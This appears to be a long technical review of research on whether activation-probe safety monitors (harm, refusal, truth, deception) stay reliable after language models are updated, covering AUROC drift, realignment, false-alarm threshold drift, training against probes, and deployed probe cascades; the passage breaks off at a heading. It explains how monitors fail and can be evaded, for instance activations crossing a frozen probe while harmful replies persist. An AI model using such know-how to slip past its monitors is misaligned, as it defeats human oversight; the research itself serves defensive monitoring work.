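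The most stable monitor has a misleading name, because it is strictly a harmfulness monitor. Its XSTest labels record whether a request is unsafe, not whether the model refuses it. XSTest contains 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that use the same alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" Duan concludes from the monitor's stability that retraining a behaviour need not damage the probe that monitors it. The experiment doesn't test that, because the safety adapter trained the model's refusals and the monitor's labels didn't depend on them.

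Duan also tried to predict each probe's loss from information available before the update, such as the layer, the original AUROC and the distance between the class means. For a family of updates that the predictor hadn't seen, its ranking of the losses correlated at 0.72 with the actual ranking, compared with 0.58 for the best table of averages. For a model it hadn't seen, it barely beat the averages (0.67 compared with 0.64). An operator could use such a predictor to decide which probes to retest first, but would still need to retest the rest.

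### Has the signal moved or disappeared?

A frozen probe can fail because the updated model no longer represents the property, or because it represents the property along a different direction. Refitting the probe distinguishes the two, because a new probe can find the property only if the model still represents it. If a probe's score falls from 0.95 to 0.85 and a refitted probe reaches 0.948, refitting has recovered 98% of the loss. In the 42 cells where Duan refitted the probe, the median recovery was 98.1%.

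A refitted probe might succeed by using a different cue, however. Realignment is a stricter test because it keeps the old probe:

1. Run the original and updated models on the same unlabelled prompts.
2. Fit a linear map A that turns each updated activation back into the original one.
3. For a new prompt with updated activation x, score Ax with the old weights w.

Since w·(Ax) = (Aᵀw)·x, this gives the same scores as a new probe with weights Aᵀw, obtained without labels.

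Duan tried it on 216 cells and repaired all 111 that had lost enough AUROC to need it. The criterion was lenient, since recovering half the loss or getting AUROC back above 0.70 counted as a repair. But recovery was nearly complete where the damage was greatest. The best maps brought the privacy probes to 0.853–0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates, and the harmfulness probes to 0.954–0.958, compared with 0.951, so fine-tuning had evidently moved the signal without destroying it. Random rotations and maps fitted on mismatched prompts made the scores worse.

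Anchored probes, which need no fitted map, also hold up better than ordinary ones after updates, as Bakker and Louizos found.

### Heavier retraining with little loss

Tsatsos trained probes on four base models using XSTest and applied them unchanged to two successors of each. One was the developer's own chat model. The other was a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 samples prepared with its stronger model, R1. Each test used types of prompts that were not in the probe's training data.

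| Base model and successor | Probe on base model | Same probe on successor | Successor's own probe | Turn of the safety direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, distilled | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 | 34.9° |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, chat | 0.878 | 0.872 | 0.899 | 33.6° |
| Llama-3.1-8B, distilled | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 | 35.1° |
| Llama-3.1-8B, chat | 0.908 | 0.925 | 0.948 | 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B, distilled | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 | 31.2° |
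| Qwen2.5-14B, chat | 0.899 | 0.926 | 0.951 | 17.4° |
| Qwen2.5-32B, distilled | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 | 30.5° |
| Qwen2.5-32B, chat | 0.931 | 0.938 | 0.948 | 17.1° |

The safety direction, the difference of means between unsafe and safe prompts, rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probe's AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. With 450 prompts, the intervals around these changes are wide enough that one model's AUROC could have fallen by up to about 0.045.

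Tsatsos also built 38 directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt starts with "How". Distillation rotated these by about as much as the safety directions, so the rotation isn't specific to safety. This fits the OLMo-3 results, where supervised fine-tuning seemed to move much of activation space together.

### Why a turn of 30 degrees costs so little

Suppose a probe's scores for safe and unsafe prompts follow two normal distributions with the same spread, and let d be the distance between their means in units of that spread. Then

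AUROC = Φ(d/√2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If both classes form round clouds and the line between their means turns by an angle θ away from the probe, the probe keeps a share cos θ of the separation. With d = 2, AUROC is 0.921. A turn of 30 degrees reduces d to 1.73 and AUROC to 0.890. The probe has lost 13% of its separation but only 0.03 of AUROC, because AUROC is compressed near the top of its scale.

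Real activations vary more in some directions than in others, so the loss can be smaller or larger than cos θ suggests. For example, a successor's class means might still differ by 2 along the old probe's direction but now also differ by 1 along a new axis. The safety direction has then turned by 27 degrees, with a cosine of 0.89. If the spread along the old probe's direction stays at 1, how much the old probe misses depends on how widely prompts of the same class vary along the new axis.

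| Spread along the new axis | Best separation available | Separation the old probe keeps | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.03 | 2 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 2.24 | 2 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 2.83 | 2 | 0.71 |

A refitted probe could do much better than the old one when the new axis has little noise, but only slightly better when the axis is noisy and adds little information. In all three cases the old probe's separation remains 2, so its AUROC is unchanged.

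Similarly, in Qwen2.5-14B's chat model, the old probe captured only 88% of the available separation, less than the cosine of 0.95 predicts. Its AUROC still rose by 0.027 because the chat model separates the classes better than the base model did. Probes trained on the successors beat the base model's own probe in all eight cases.

In the four distilled models, the old probe kept 88% to 98% of the available separation, more than the 82% to 86% predicted from the angles. In the chat models, it sometimes kept more than predicted and sometimes less. Four models are too few to show that distillation systematically turns the direction in ways that don't harm the probe, but they are enough to show that a cosine can't replace testing the probe directly.

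### What the surviving probe detects

A stable AUROC means only that the probe detects about as much as before. To test how much of the probes' performance went beyond recognizing vocabulary, Tsatsos trained classifiers on the text alone. The best one, which used short character sequences, reached an AUROC of 0.728 on XSTest, 0.15 to 0.20 below the probes.

He then tested both on OR-Bench, a dataset new to the probes, with 655 toxic prompts and 1,319 benign ones that sound harmful. The probes' scores fell to between 0.67 and 0.84, and the text classifier's to 0.64. Moving the probes to the successors changed their scores by −0.015 to +0.053, so they transferred about as well as before. But the Llama-3.1-8B probe had beaten the text classifier by only 0.03, with overlapping intervals, so an operator who reused it would have gained little.

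At their default threshold of a 0.5 predicted probability of harm, the base models' probes flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts and at most 3% of ordinary instructions. They also flagged 29% to 42% of the benign prompts that sound harmful, so they partly detect the appearance of harm.

Changing the dataset lowered AUROC far more than changing the model did. *Getting the Parameters Right* (2026) reports the same for probes that detect wrong parameters when a model calls a software tool. A probe from one checkpoint had an AUROC of 0.982 on the next checkpoint, compared with 0.986 on its own. On a different benchmark, AUROC dropped to 0.770 for Qwen3-8B and 0.711 for Llama-3.1-8B.

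### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Most of the difference between Duan's and Tsatsos's results disappears when the comparison is limited to the same prompts. Duan's refusal monitor and Tsatsos's probes both use XSTest, and Duan's monitor had a median loss of only 0.005 and never fell below 0.70. Duan's large losses came from other monitors, especially privacy, which Tsatsos didn't test. The amount of training doesn't explain the difference, since Tsatsos's successor models had changed far more than a model with a small adapter.

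The property a monitor detects can't explain this alone, and the choice of prompts evidently matters too. Duan's harmfulness monitor lost at least 0.05 in 36% of cells, while the XSTest monitor, which also detects harmful requests, lost that much in 8%.

The kind of training in an update may matter more than the amount. Duan's harmfulness probe lost only 0.017 under the privacy adapter, and safety training caused most of its loss. DeepSeek's distillation used reasoning traces, which put little pressure on a model to change how it represents dangerous requests. But the chat models in Tsatsos's study had also undergone their developers' post-training, and the probes did at least as well on three of the four. Tsatsos excluded checkpoints trained only by reinforcement learning because they had changed too little to test transfer. Their activations had cosines of at least 0.9998 with the base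 model's.

*Fighting the drift*, a concurrent study of OLMo-3 7B and Qwen3-4B, tracked frozen probes through supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. According to Shire and Kim, it found that most of the gap between frozen and refitted probes was already present after supervised fine-tuning. That matches the direction cosines in OLMo-3, which hardly changed in the later stages. The study also qualifies Duan's result on repair, because realignment closed much of the gap but sometimes did worse than refitting, and sometimes worse than keeping the frozen probe.

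The two studies also took activations from different places. Duan used the last token of the prompt in its chat template, while Tsatsos averaged the last eight tokens of the raw text. Fine-tuning may change the end of the template more, since that is where a chat model prepares its answer. Laubrock found some support for this in two models with checkpoints for each training stage. From the middle layers on, copying activations from one checkpoint to another carried over the change in the model's answers when they came from the tokens after a text, but not when they came from the text itself. However, no one has tested frozen probes while varying only the token position. Duan's probes lost more when moved to the model's response (0.082, compared with 0.030 on the prompt), so they are vulnerable beyond the end of the template too.

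Finally, the two studies summarise their results differently. Duan counts cells that lost at least 0.05, but a loss of that size reflects a larger proportional loss of separation when the probe starts higher. By the formula above, a probe that falls by 0.05 loses about 35% of its separation if it starts at 0.993, but only 19% if it starts at 0.848. Applied to Duan's medians, the formula gives typical separation losses of about 8% for the refusal monitor, 12% for harmfulness and high stakes, and 31% for privacy. Privacy is still the most fragile, but its loss is about four times the refusal monitor's instead of seven times.

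Tsatsos reports averages, which can hide large individual losses. In one check with a fixed layer, the distilled Llama lost 0.019 on average but 0.125 on questions about historical events. He also chose the best layer, whereas Duan pooled six layers. This difference probably matters little here, because a simple difference-of-means classifier lost at most 0.030 at any layer of any successor.

Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B with nine LoRA adapters, and their harm probes lost a median of only 0.009. They contrast this with Bakker and Louizos, who trained Qwen2.5 models on a few hundred refusal examples. Ordinary probes in that experiment lost 0.051 to 0.097 on XSTest, averaged over layers, so XSTest probes are not always stable. The two experiments differ in model, data, task and amount of training, and the evidence doesn't show which of these differences explains the gap.

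### When an update changes what the model treats as true

An update can change the right answers for a truth probe, unlike those for a harm probe, as well as the model's activations. If a truth probe's score falls after an update, the probe may have stopped working, or it may be correctly detecting that the model now treats different statements as true.

Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, ran an experiment that helps separate the two. They fitted truth probes on unmodified chat models, using 1,600 statements about cities, numbers, translations and general facts. They then fine-tuned the models on about 40,000 synthetic documents describing an invented AI system and the company behind it. This made the models treat the invented system as real and, as a side effect, made them more likely to accept fictional characters and unrelated made-up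 names, such as "Orrenhaus Labs".

The team compared two ways of training on the same documents. Direct training updates the chat model itself, while grafting trains an adapter on the base model and then adds it to the chat model. The next table gives the AUROC of the frozen probes, averaged over four sets of documents.

| Model | True and false factual statements | Real and invented entities |
|---|---|---|
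| Qwen3-14B, unmodified | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-14B, direct training | 0.98 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-14B, grafted | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, unmodified | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, direct training | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, grafted | 1.00 | 0.83 |

The factual statements serve as a control, because nothing in the documents should change what the models treat as true about cities or translations. In Qwen, the frozen probe still classified these statements well but became much worse at telling real entities from invented ones. The model's own answers changed in the same way. The probability it gave to a made-up entity being real rose from about 6% to 60% after direct training, but only to 23% after grafting. Most of the fall in AUROC therefore probably reflects a change in what the model treats as true.

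Some of it may still be damage to the probe. The control statements were an easy test because they were of the same kinds as the training data. In a chat format without a system prompt, AUROC on these statements fell from 0.98 to 0.90 after direct training.

Direct training raised the probability Llama gave to made-up entities from 21% to 71%, but the frozen probe ranked real and made-up entities almost as well as before. The gap between the probe's average scores for the two groups shrank from 29 to 11 percentage points, a change that was not visible in AUROC. Llama may also have kept representing the difference while its answers stopped reflecting it, as Laubrock found for judgements of authorship.

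An operator who applies an existing truth or deception probe to an updated model needs control statements on topics the update shouldn't affect. If the probe's scores fall on the controls too, the probe needs refitting. If they fall only on topics covered by the new training data, the model may have learned something false.

### When the probe is part of the training

In all these updates, nothing in the training objective depended on the probe. Developers can also train a model directly against a probe, penalising activations that it classifies as harmful or dishonest. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tested this on models that complied with harmful requests, including a Llama 3 8B whose refusal direction had been removed. At each step, the model wrote replies, a probe scored the activation h at every token, and the training minimised

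average of max(0, 1 + z(h)) + β · KL.

Here z(h) is the probe's score, where a positive score means harmful. The first term is zero once every score is −1 or lower. The second term penalises changes in the model's predictions on ordinary requests. The study compared three ways of handling the probe during training.

| Regime | What happens to the probe after each step | Effect on harmful replies |
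|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Nothing | The penalty falls to zero but the harm persists |
| Continuously updated | Training continues from its current weights | Large reduction |
| Retrained | A new probe replaces it | Large reduction |

When the probe was frozen, a language model grading the replies from 0 to 1 still gave them harmfulness scores above 0.40. The activations had crossed the probe's boundary while the behaviour stayed the same. The frozen probe no longer flagged the harmful activations, but they remained separable from the benign ones because both had moved together.

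The updated probes rotated by up to 90 degrees as they followed the activations. Training against them changed the models' behaviour, but not always as intended. The models almost never refused outright. When asked how to make a bomb, one model gave a recipe for a "bomb" chicken dish, and many other replies were garbled. Training Qwen3-14B against dishonesty probes worked better, raising its honesty score on the MASK benchmark from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75 for the probe designs with reported scores, and its replies stayed coherent.

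New linear probes fitted after training reached AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness and 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty, close to the scores on the original models. Linear probes could therefore still detect both properties, even after training against a frozen harmfulness probe. However, this test used labelled replies from existing datasets. It shows that a trained model still represents the difference between harmful and harmless text, but not that a new probe would catch the model's own harmful replies.

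## False alarm rates at a fixed threshold after an update

Duan and Tsatsos judged frozen probes mainly by AUROC, which can stay the same while an update changes how many harmless prompts cross a monitor's threshold. The size of the change in the false-positive rate depends on how the update shifts and spreads the scores.

### How a shift or a change of spread moves the rate

Suppose a probe's scores on benign prompts are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and its scores on harmful prompts have mean 2.5 and the same spread. AUROC is 0.961. A threshold of T = 2.33 flags 1% of benign prompts and catches 57% of harmful ones. If an update changes the benign mean to μ and the benign standard deviation to σ, the false-positive rate at the old threshold becomes

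1 − Φ((T − μ)/σ),

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. After an upward shift of 1.3, the threshold is only 1.03 standard deviations above the benign mean, and 15% of benign prompts exceed it. The next table also shows what happens when an update stretches or compresses all the scores around the benign mean.

| Change to every score | Benign prompts flagged | Harmful prompts caught |
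|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 57% |
| Up by 1.3 | 15% | 93% |
| Down by 1.3 | 0.01% | 13% |
| Stretched by a factor of 1.5 | 6% | 83% |
| Compressed by a factor of 0.8 | 0.2% | 34% |

AUROC is 0.961 in every row because none of these changes alters the order of the scores. An update can also bring the two classes closer together, which lowers AUROC and needs a different remedy. Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, compared the two kinds of damage on artificial scores. A shift left AUROC unchanged but lowered accuracy at a fixed threshold from 0.735 to 0.550, and refitting the threshold recovered 91% of the accuracy lost to a large shift. When the signal was weaker, refitting recovered only 17% to 37% of the lost accuracy. An operator can tell which has happened by scoring the same prompts with the old and new models and regressing the new scores on the old ones, since a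 shift adds a constant and a weaker signal flattens the slope.

Even without an update, a high AUROC doesn't guarantee a high detection rate, as the *AgentDecept* results showed. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), monitors with AUROCs of 0.957 and 0.935 caught only 64.2% and 71.9% of positives at thresholds set in advance for a 5% false alarm rate. The paper also points out that when a monitor checks an agent many times during one task, the false alarm rate per check doesn't determine how many tasks trigger an alarm. With 20 independent checks per task, a 1% rate per check would interrupt 18% of harmless tasks, and a rise to 3% would interrupt 46%. Checks within a task are usually correlated, so the real figures would be lower.

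### Sixteen public updates

Shire and Kim tested how a fixed threshold performs after the model is updated. They trained logistic-regression probes to detect harmful prompts from two safety datasets, Aegis 2.0 and WildGuardMix, and set each threshold to flag 1% of a separate set of benign prompts. They then kept the probe, its layer and its threshold, and ran the prompts through the updated model. They tested 16 updates between public models, two of them on both datasets, which gave 18 pairings of update and dataset, or cells, with five probe seeds each.

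A threshold set for a 1% false alarm rate on 1,000 prompts is noisy because it depends on only about ten of them. To average out this noise, they split the benign prompts at random 1,000 times, each time using one part to set the threshold and the other to test it.

In the study, a threshold "fails closed" if its false-positive rate at least doubles and "fails open" if the rate falls to half or less. The table shows half of the cells, with the first four from the study's first phase and the other five from its second.

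| Update | New rate ÷ old rate, 1% target | New rate ÷ old rate, 5% target | Harmful prompts caught at the 1% threshold | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to chat (Aegis) | 17.4 | 5.2 | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to chat | 6.8 | 3.0 | 41% → 68% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base | 3.2 | 1.8 | 42% → 57% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base to chat | 1.6 | 1.2 | 37% → 43% | 0.909 → 0.913 |
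| OLMo-2-7B, base to SFT | 5.9 | 3.7 | 71% → 90% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
| Llama-3-8B chat to Llama-3.1-8B chat | 2.3 | 1.6 | 77% → 84% | 0.981 → 0.981 |
| OLMo-2-7B, SFT to DPO | 1.1 | 1.0 | 83% → 84% | 0.986 → 0.986 |
| Tülu-3-8B, SFT to DPO | 0.8 | 0.6 | 83% → 78% | 0.987 → 0.986 |
| Mistral-7B chat, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 0.1 | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

In the worst cell, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The ratio in the table is higher than 15 because it averages the ratios from the separate divisions. AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18 cells, and no probe would have counted as stale under Duan's AUROC criteria.

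In all ten cells that failed closed, detection of harmful prompts also rose, as expected if the update simply raised the scores. Four of the ten are borderline, since their ratios range from below 2 to above it across the random divisions. Only one threshold failed open, and it did so clearly. After the update to Mistral's second chat release, false alarms fell by about 95% and detection halved, while AUROC fell by only 0.004.

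### Does the kind of update matter?

The threshold failed closed in eight of the nine cells in the first phase. In the second phase, it failed closed in two of nine cells and failed open in one. Six of the seven first-phase updates turned a base model into a chat model, while all but one of the second-phase updates started from an already post-trained model. The step from base to chat may therefore cause most of the failures.

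However, Shire and Kim also changed the prompt format and which tokens the probe read. In the first phase, both models received raw text, and the probe read an average over all tokens. In the second, chat models received prompts in their usual template, and the probe read only the user's message. The first phase also mostly used Aegis 2.0, while the second used only WildGuardMix. The dataset probably isn't the main reason for the difference, because both first-phase cells on WildGuardMix also failed closed. But the comparison can't separate the effect of the kind of update from the effect of the prompt format.

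The input format may matter a good deal, because in both second-phase cells that failed closed, the update also changed the text that the model received. Llama-3.1 added a default system message, and OLMo-2 went from raw text to a chat template. When the probes read the last template token instead, the OLMo-2 threshold stayed within the limits and the Llama threshold failed open. That test also reselected the layer and penalty, so it doesn't isolate the effect of token position. The step from Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B shows that an update can triple false alarms without any chat training, although this release also changed how the model encodes token positions.

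A more controlled experiment suggests that the training data matter. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B v0.1 on either general instructions (Alpaca) or safety preferences (PKU-SafeRLHF), using the same number of steps and the same prompt format. After 25 steps, the false-positive rate differed from its target by a typical factor of 1.6 across layers with Alpaca and 10 with PKU-SafeRLHF. The error was larger at 25 steps than at 100 or 400. Each condition had only one training run, so some of the difference between datasets could be due to chance.

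Both fine-tunes moved the average benign activation almost at right angles to the probe. At the probe's chosen layer, the cosine between this movement and the probe direction was 0.041 for the safety data and −0.001 for Alpaca. But a long movement can shift the scores even when the cosine is small. With each coordinate measured in standard deviations, the movement had a length of 51 for the safety data and 29 for Alpaca. Multiplying length by cosine gives a movement along the probe of about 2.1 towards harmful for the safety data and 0.04 towards harmless for Alpaca.

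### A looser target

Only five of the 18 thresholds failed closed at a 5% target, but this doesn't make a looser target safer. In the normal example, an upward shift of 0.3 raises a 1% false alarm rate to 2.1% and a 5% rate to 8.9%. Only the 1% rate doubles, but the shift adds more than three times as many false alarms at 5%. Five of Shire and Kim's cells also changed category between the two targets, with ratios of 2.1 to 3.2 at 1% and 1.6 to 1.8 at 5%.

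*The base case*, an anonymous paper submitted to ACL Rolling Review in October 2026, also used a 5% target. It studied OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-8B, an open model from Switzerland. According to Shire and Kim, it trained probes on the base and post-training checkpoints of each model, then applied every probe unchanged to the other checkpoints and to fine-tuned versions of the last checkpoint. The rankings stayed stable, but the false-positive rate drifted. Updates to an already post-trained model changed the rate less than updates to a base model did.

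That agrees with the contrast between Shire and Kim's two phases and makes it more likely that the kind of update matters. But turning a base model into a chat model often changes the prompt format too, so the question isn't settled.

### Explaining the change with a mean and a spread

A shift alone doesn't explain the worst cell. A shift of 1.3 that raised the 1% rate to 15% would also have raised a 5% rate to 36%, but the measured ratio of 5.2 implies only about 26%. If the scores were normally distributed, a shift of about 0.5 and a 1.8-fold increase in spread would fit both rates.

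Shire and Kim's two-moment model makes this kind of correction without assuming that scores are normal. It takes the mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀ of the benign scores before the update, and the corresponding μ₁ and σ₁ afterwards. It then replaces each old score x with

μ₁ + (x − μ₀) · σ₁/σ₀

and counts how many of the results reach the threshold. With a shift of 0.5 and a spread of 1.8, for example, a benign prompt that used to score 1.2 would now score 2.66 and set off an alarm at 2.33.

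The researchers registered their predictions for the second phase before computing any of its evaluation scores. Their model allowed both the average score and the spread of scores to change. It came within a factor of 1.5 of the measured change in the false alarm rate in 90.5% of the 63 cells, which covered the nine updates at up to seven layers each. A version that allowed only the average to shift did so in 73.0%. Many cells were easy because the rate had barely moved. In the 22 where it had moved, the full model was that close in 17 and the shift-only version in nine. Operators who correct for a change in the average score but not in the spread will therefore often set the wrong threshold. The model needs scores from after the update, so it can't forecast the change, only explain it afterward.

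The same two numbers also give a check that needs no new labels. After an update, an operator runs the stored benign prompts through the new model and computes the mean and standard deviation of their scores. Assuming the scores are normally distributed, the operator estimates the false-positive rate with the formula from the worked example. The operator then compares this with the same estimate for the old model and flags the update if the rate has at least doubled or at least halved.

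Shire and Kim tested this check on prompts not used in the estimate, across 156 combinations of first-phase update, dataset and layer. The threshold had failed open or closed in about 103 of them. They compared the check with an AUROC rule based on Duan's criteria, a direct count of stored benign prompts above the threshold, and a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which looks for any change in the distribution of benign scores.

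| Check | Damaged cells flagged | Undamaged cells cleared |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC rule | 1.9% | 100% |
| Estimated false-positive rate | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Direct count | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | 96.6% | 54.3% |

The AUROC rule flagged only two of the 156 cells, although it is the only one of the four rules to use labelled harmful prompts. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test caught the most damage but raised false alarms on nearly half of the harmless changes, because scores can change without many benign prompts crossing the threshold. The 156 cells come from only seven updates, so these rates are less certain than the number of cells suggests.

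Counting is simpler than estimating and worked about as well, but the estimate is more useful when an operator has few stored prompts. With 200 prompts, only about two exceed a 1% threshold, so the count is very noisy. The estimate uses all 200 scores, and at that size it distinguished damaged from undamaged cells better than the count did.

### Repairing the threshold

The most direct repair is to reset the threshold by scoring the stored benign prompts with the updated model and choosing the value that 1% of them reach. Shire and Kim compared this with two repairs that can use live traffic. The first resets the threshold to flag the same share of traffic as before. The second keeps the threshold but recomputes the mean and standard deviation that the probe uses to standardise each coordinate. The table gives the false-positive rates for each repair over the nine first-phase cells, where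 the target was 1%.

| Repair | False-positive rate afterwards |
|---|---|
| Reset the threshold on stored benign prompts | 0.98% to 1.02% |
| Reset the threshold on new benign prompts | 0.96% to 1.02% |
| Keep the flagged share of traffic constant, 1% of it harmful | 0.98% to 1.09% |
| The same, but harmful traffic rises from 1% to 5% | 0.12% to 0.31% |
| Restandardise on the probe's training prompts, half of them harmful | 1.01% to 1.71% |
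| Restandardise on traffic, 1% of it harmful | 4.7% to 24.4% |

Resetting the threshold to keep the flagged share constant fails when attacks become more common, which is when an operator most needs the monitor. Suppose 1% of traffic is harmful and the probe flags 40% of it, along with 1% of benign traffic, for a total of 1.4% of all traffic. If harmful traffic rises to 5%, flagging only 28% of it would reach that total, even with no false alarms. Keeping the share constant therefore requires a higher threshold, and in the Aegis cells detection fell to between 20% and 23%.

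Restandardising on traffic fails for a different reason. The probe was trained on data that were half harmful, so the original average lay between the two classes. Recomputing the average on mostly benign traffic moves it close to the benign prompts, which raises their scores.

Realignment, which maps the new activations back to the old ones, also doesn't reliably correct the false-positive rate. The probes kept their AUROC in every test, with or without realignment. Shire and Kim counted how often the false-positive rate was still wrong by more than a factor of 1.5 after realignment.

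| Map | First phase | Second phase | Fine-tuned Mistral models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Procrustes | 6 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 3 of 9 |

One possible reason is that ridge regression predicts only part of the variation in the old activations, which can compress the scores. In the normal example, scaling the scores by 0.8 lowers the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.2%. A rotation doesn't shrink activations, which may be why Procrustes did better here. But in other comparisons, which map did better depended on the probe's penalty, so this explanation is uncertain. An operator who realigns a probe still has to measure its false-positive rate.

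Resetting the threshold takes little computation, and it also worked for a small neural-network probe whose threshold had failed in much the same way. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) extends the idea to all thresholds. At each release, the method converts raw scores to a scale on which 1% of benign inputs always score 0.3 or higher and 0.1% score 0.5 or higher. Systems that act on the scores can then keep their settings when the detector changes.

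A reset threshold is valid only for the kind of prompt used to set it. *The base case* found that matching the old threshold's decisions on benign inputs restored the intended false alarm rate only when those inputs came from the population on which the threshold had been validated. Shire and Kim found that when Phi-3-mini was updated to Phi-3.5-mini, false alarms rose by 17% on ordinary benign prompts but more than doubled on XSTest's safe prompts, which sound dangerous. They also found that, at one middle layer of Mistral-7B, the base-to-chat update raised the share of these safe prompts flagged from 5% to 48%. An operator whose users often ask about medicine or security would need such prompts in the reference set.

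The reference prompts and the update must also come from a trusted source, because an attacker who controls either can defeat these checks and repairs.

### What benign prompts can't show about missed detections

Benign scores determine the false-positive rate but don't constrain harmful scores. Suppose an update raises benign scores by 1.3 in the normal-distribution example. If harmful scores also rise by 1.3, resetting the threshold restores both the 1% false-positive rate and the 57% detection rate. If harmful scores rise by only 0.8, the reset gives the same threshold and false-positive rate, but detection falls to 37%. Berlin accepts this limit and treats detection as a separate test, noting that a detector whose detection rate had collapsed would still calibrate to the same scale.

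A mild version of this happened in Mistral-7B's base-to-chat update.

| Dataset | Caught before the update | Caught after, old threshold | Caught after, reset threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | 39.6% | 79.1% | 35.1% |
| WildGuardMix | 71.3% | 89.4% | 62.6% |

After the threshold was reset, the probe caught fewer harmful prompts than before the update at the same false-positive rate. The loss on WildGuardMix was almost 9 percentage points, although AUROC had fallen by only 0.004. Detection had seemed to improve with the old threshold, but most of that gain came from flagging more prompts of every kind, harmful and benign. The stored benign prompts would not have revealed the loss. This kind of loss may be uncommon, since detection after the reset stayed close to its old level or exceeded it in the other seven first-phase cells.

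More elaborate corrections can't avoid the problem if they use only unlabelled scores. *Rankings survive, scales drift* (2026), which Shire and Kim cite, showed that no such correction can give well-calibrated probabilities after every update. That paper studied probes that predict a vision-language model's errors.

To measure missed detections, an operator needs positive examples. The operator can reuse the labelled prompts from before the update for a harm probe, but a deception probe needs new examples, because a probe that still detects the previous model's lies may miss the updated model's.

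## How deployed probe monitors are maintained

To measure how often a monitor misses what it should detect, an operator needs labelled positive examples. The live probes that developers have described look for misuse by users, and labelled examples of that are plentiful. There are far fewer for deception by the model itself.

### Where probes run in live systems

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) describe probes they built to detect prompts that ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. Their findings informed the misuse probes in public versions of Gemini. They don't say what Gemini does when a live probe flags possible misuse, and the error rates they report are for research probes, which may differ from the live ones.

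Their preferred probe is nonlinear. It passes each token's activation through a small neural network, takes a weighted average over every window of ten tokens, and uses the highest average as the prompt's score. They chose thresholds by minimising a weighted error in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack. The next table compares this probe with a linear probe that averages over all tokens, and with Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted as a classifier.

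| Test prompts | Linear probe | Preferred probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests, wrongly flagged | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions, wrongly flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attacks, missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks within very long prompts, missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over several turns, missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
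| Attacks rewritten as stories, missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The linear probe missed nearly every attack in very long prompts because averaging over so many tokens diluted the harmful request. An operator who retested it only on short prompts after an update would not have seen the problem. Kramár and colleagues also combined the preferred probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which classified only the prompts where the probe's result was uncertain. Sending Gemini about 8% of prompts gave a lower error than either classifier alone, although the error bars are wide.

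Anthropic uses a similar cascade. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe scores the model's activations throughout each exchange. If the score passes a threshold, a second classifier, fine-tuned from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, scores the text. The system then uses a weighted sum of the two scores, 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier, to decide whether to refuse.

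The system ran as a shadow deployment in December 2025, scoring live traffic without acting on it. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Some of the flagged exchanges may have been harmful, so the 0.05% is not a false-positive rate. Hired testers found one serious vulnerability in about 1,700 hours of trying to break the system.

Anthropic applied the same design to cyberattacks in 2026. According to Anthropic's June *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a probe screens all of Fable 5's traffic and a language-model classifier examines whatever the probe flags. When the system blocks a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answers instead. The safeguards flagged 407 of 410 test runs in which the model tried to write exploits, after an average of 27 turns. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Fable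 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes the same two stages and reports fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch. These results are for the combined safeguards, so they don't show how often the probe alone is wrong.

If an update raises the probe's scores in a cascade, more traffic reaches the second classifier, which uses more compute but can prevent many of the extra refusals. If the scores fall, harmful exchanges may never reach the second classifier, so it can't correct the error. In Cunningham and colleagues' system, the final score is a weighted sum, so a rise of 1 in the probe's score adds 0.55 to the final score of every escalated exchange, even if the classifier's judgement is unchanged. An operator therefore has to recheck the thresholds for both escalation and refusal after an update.

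### Whether developers refit their probes

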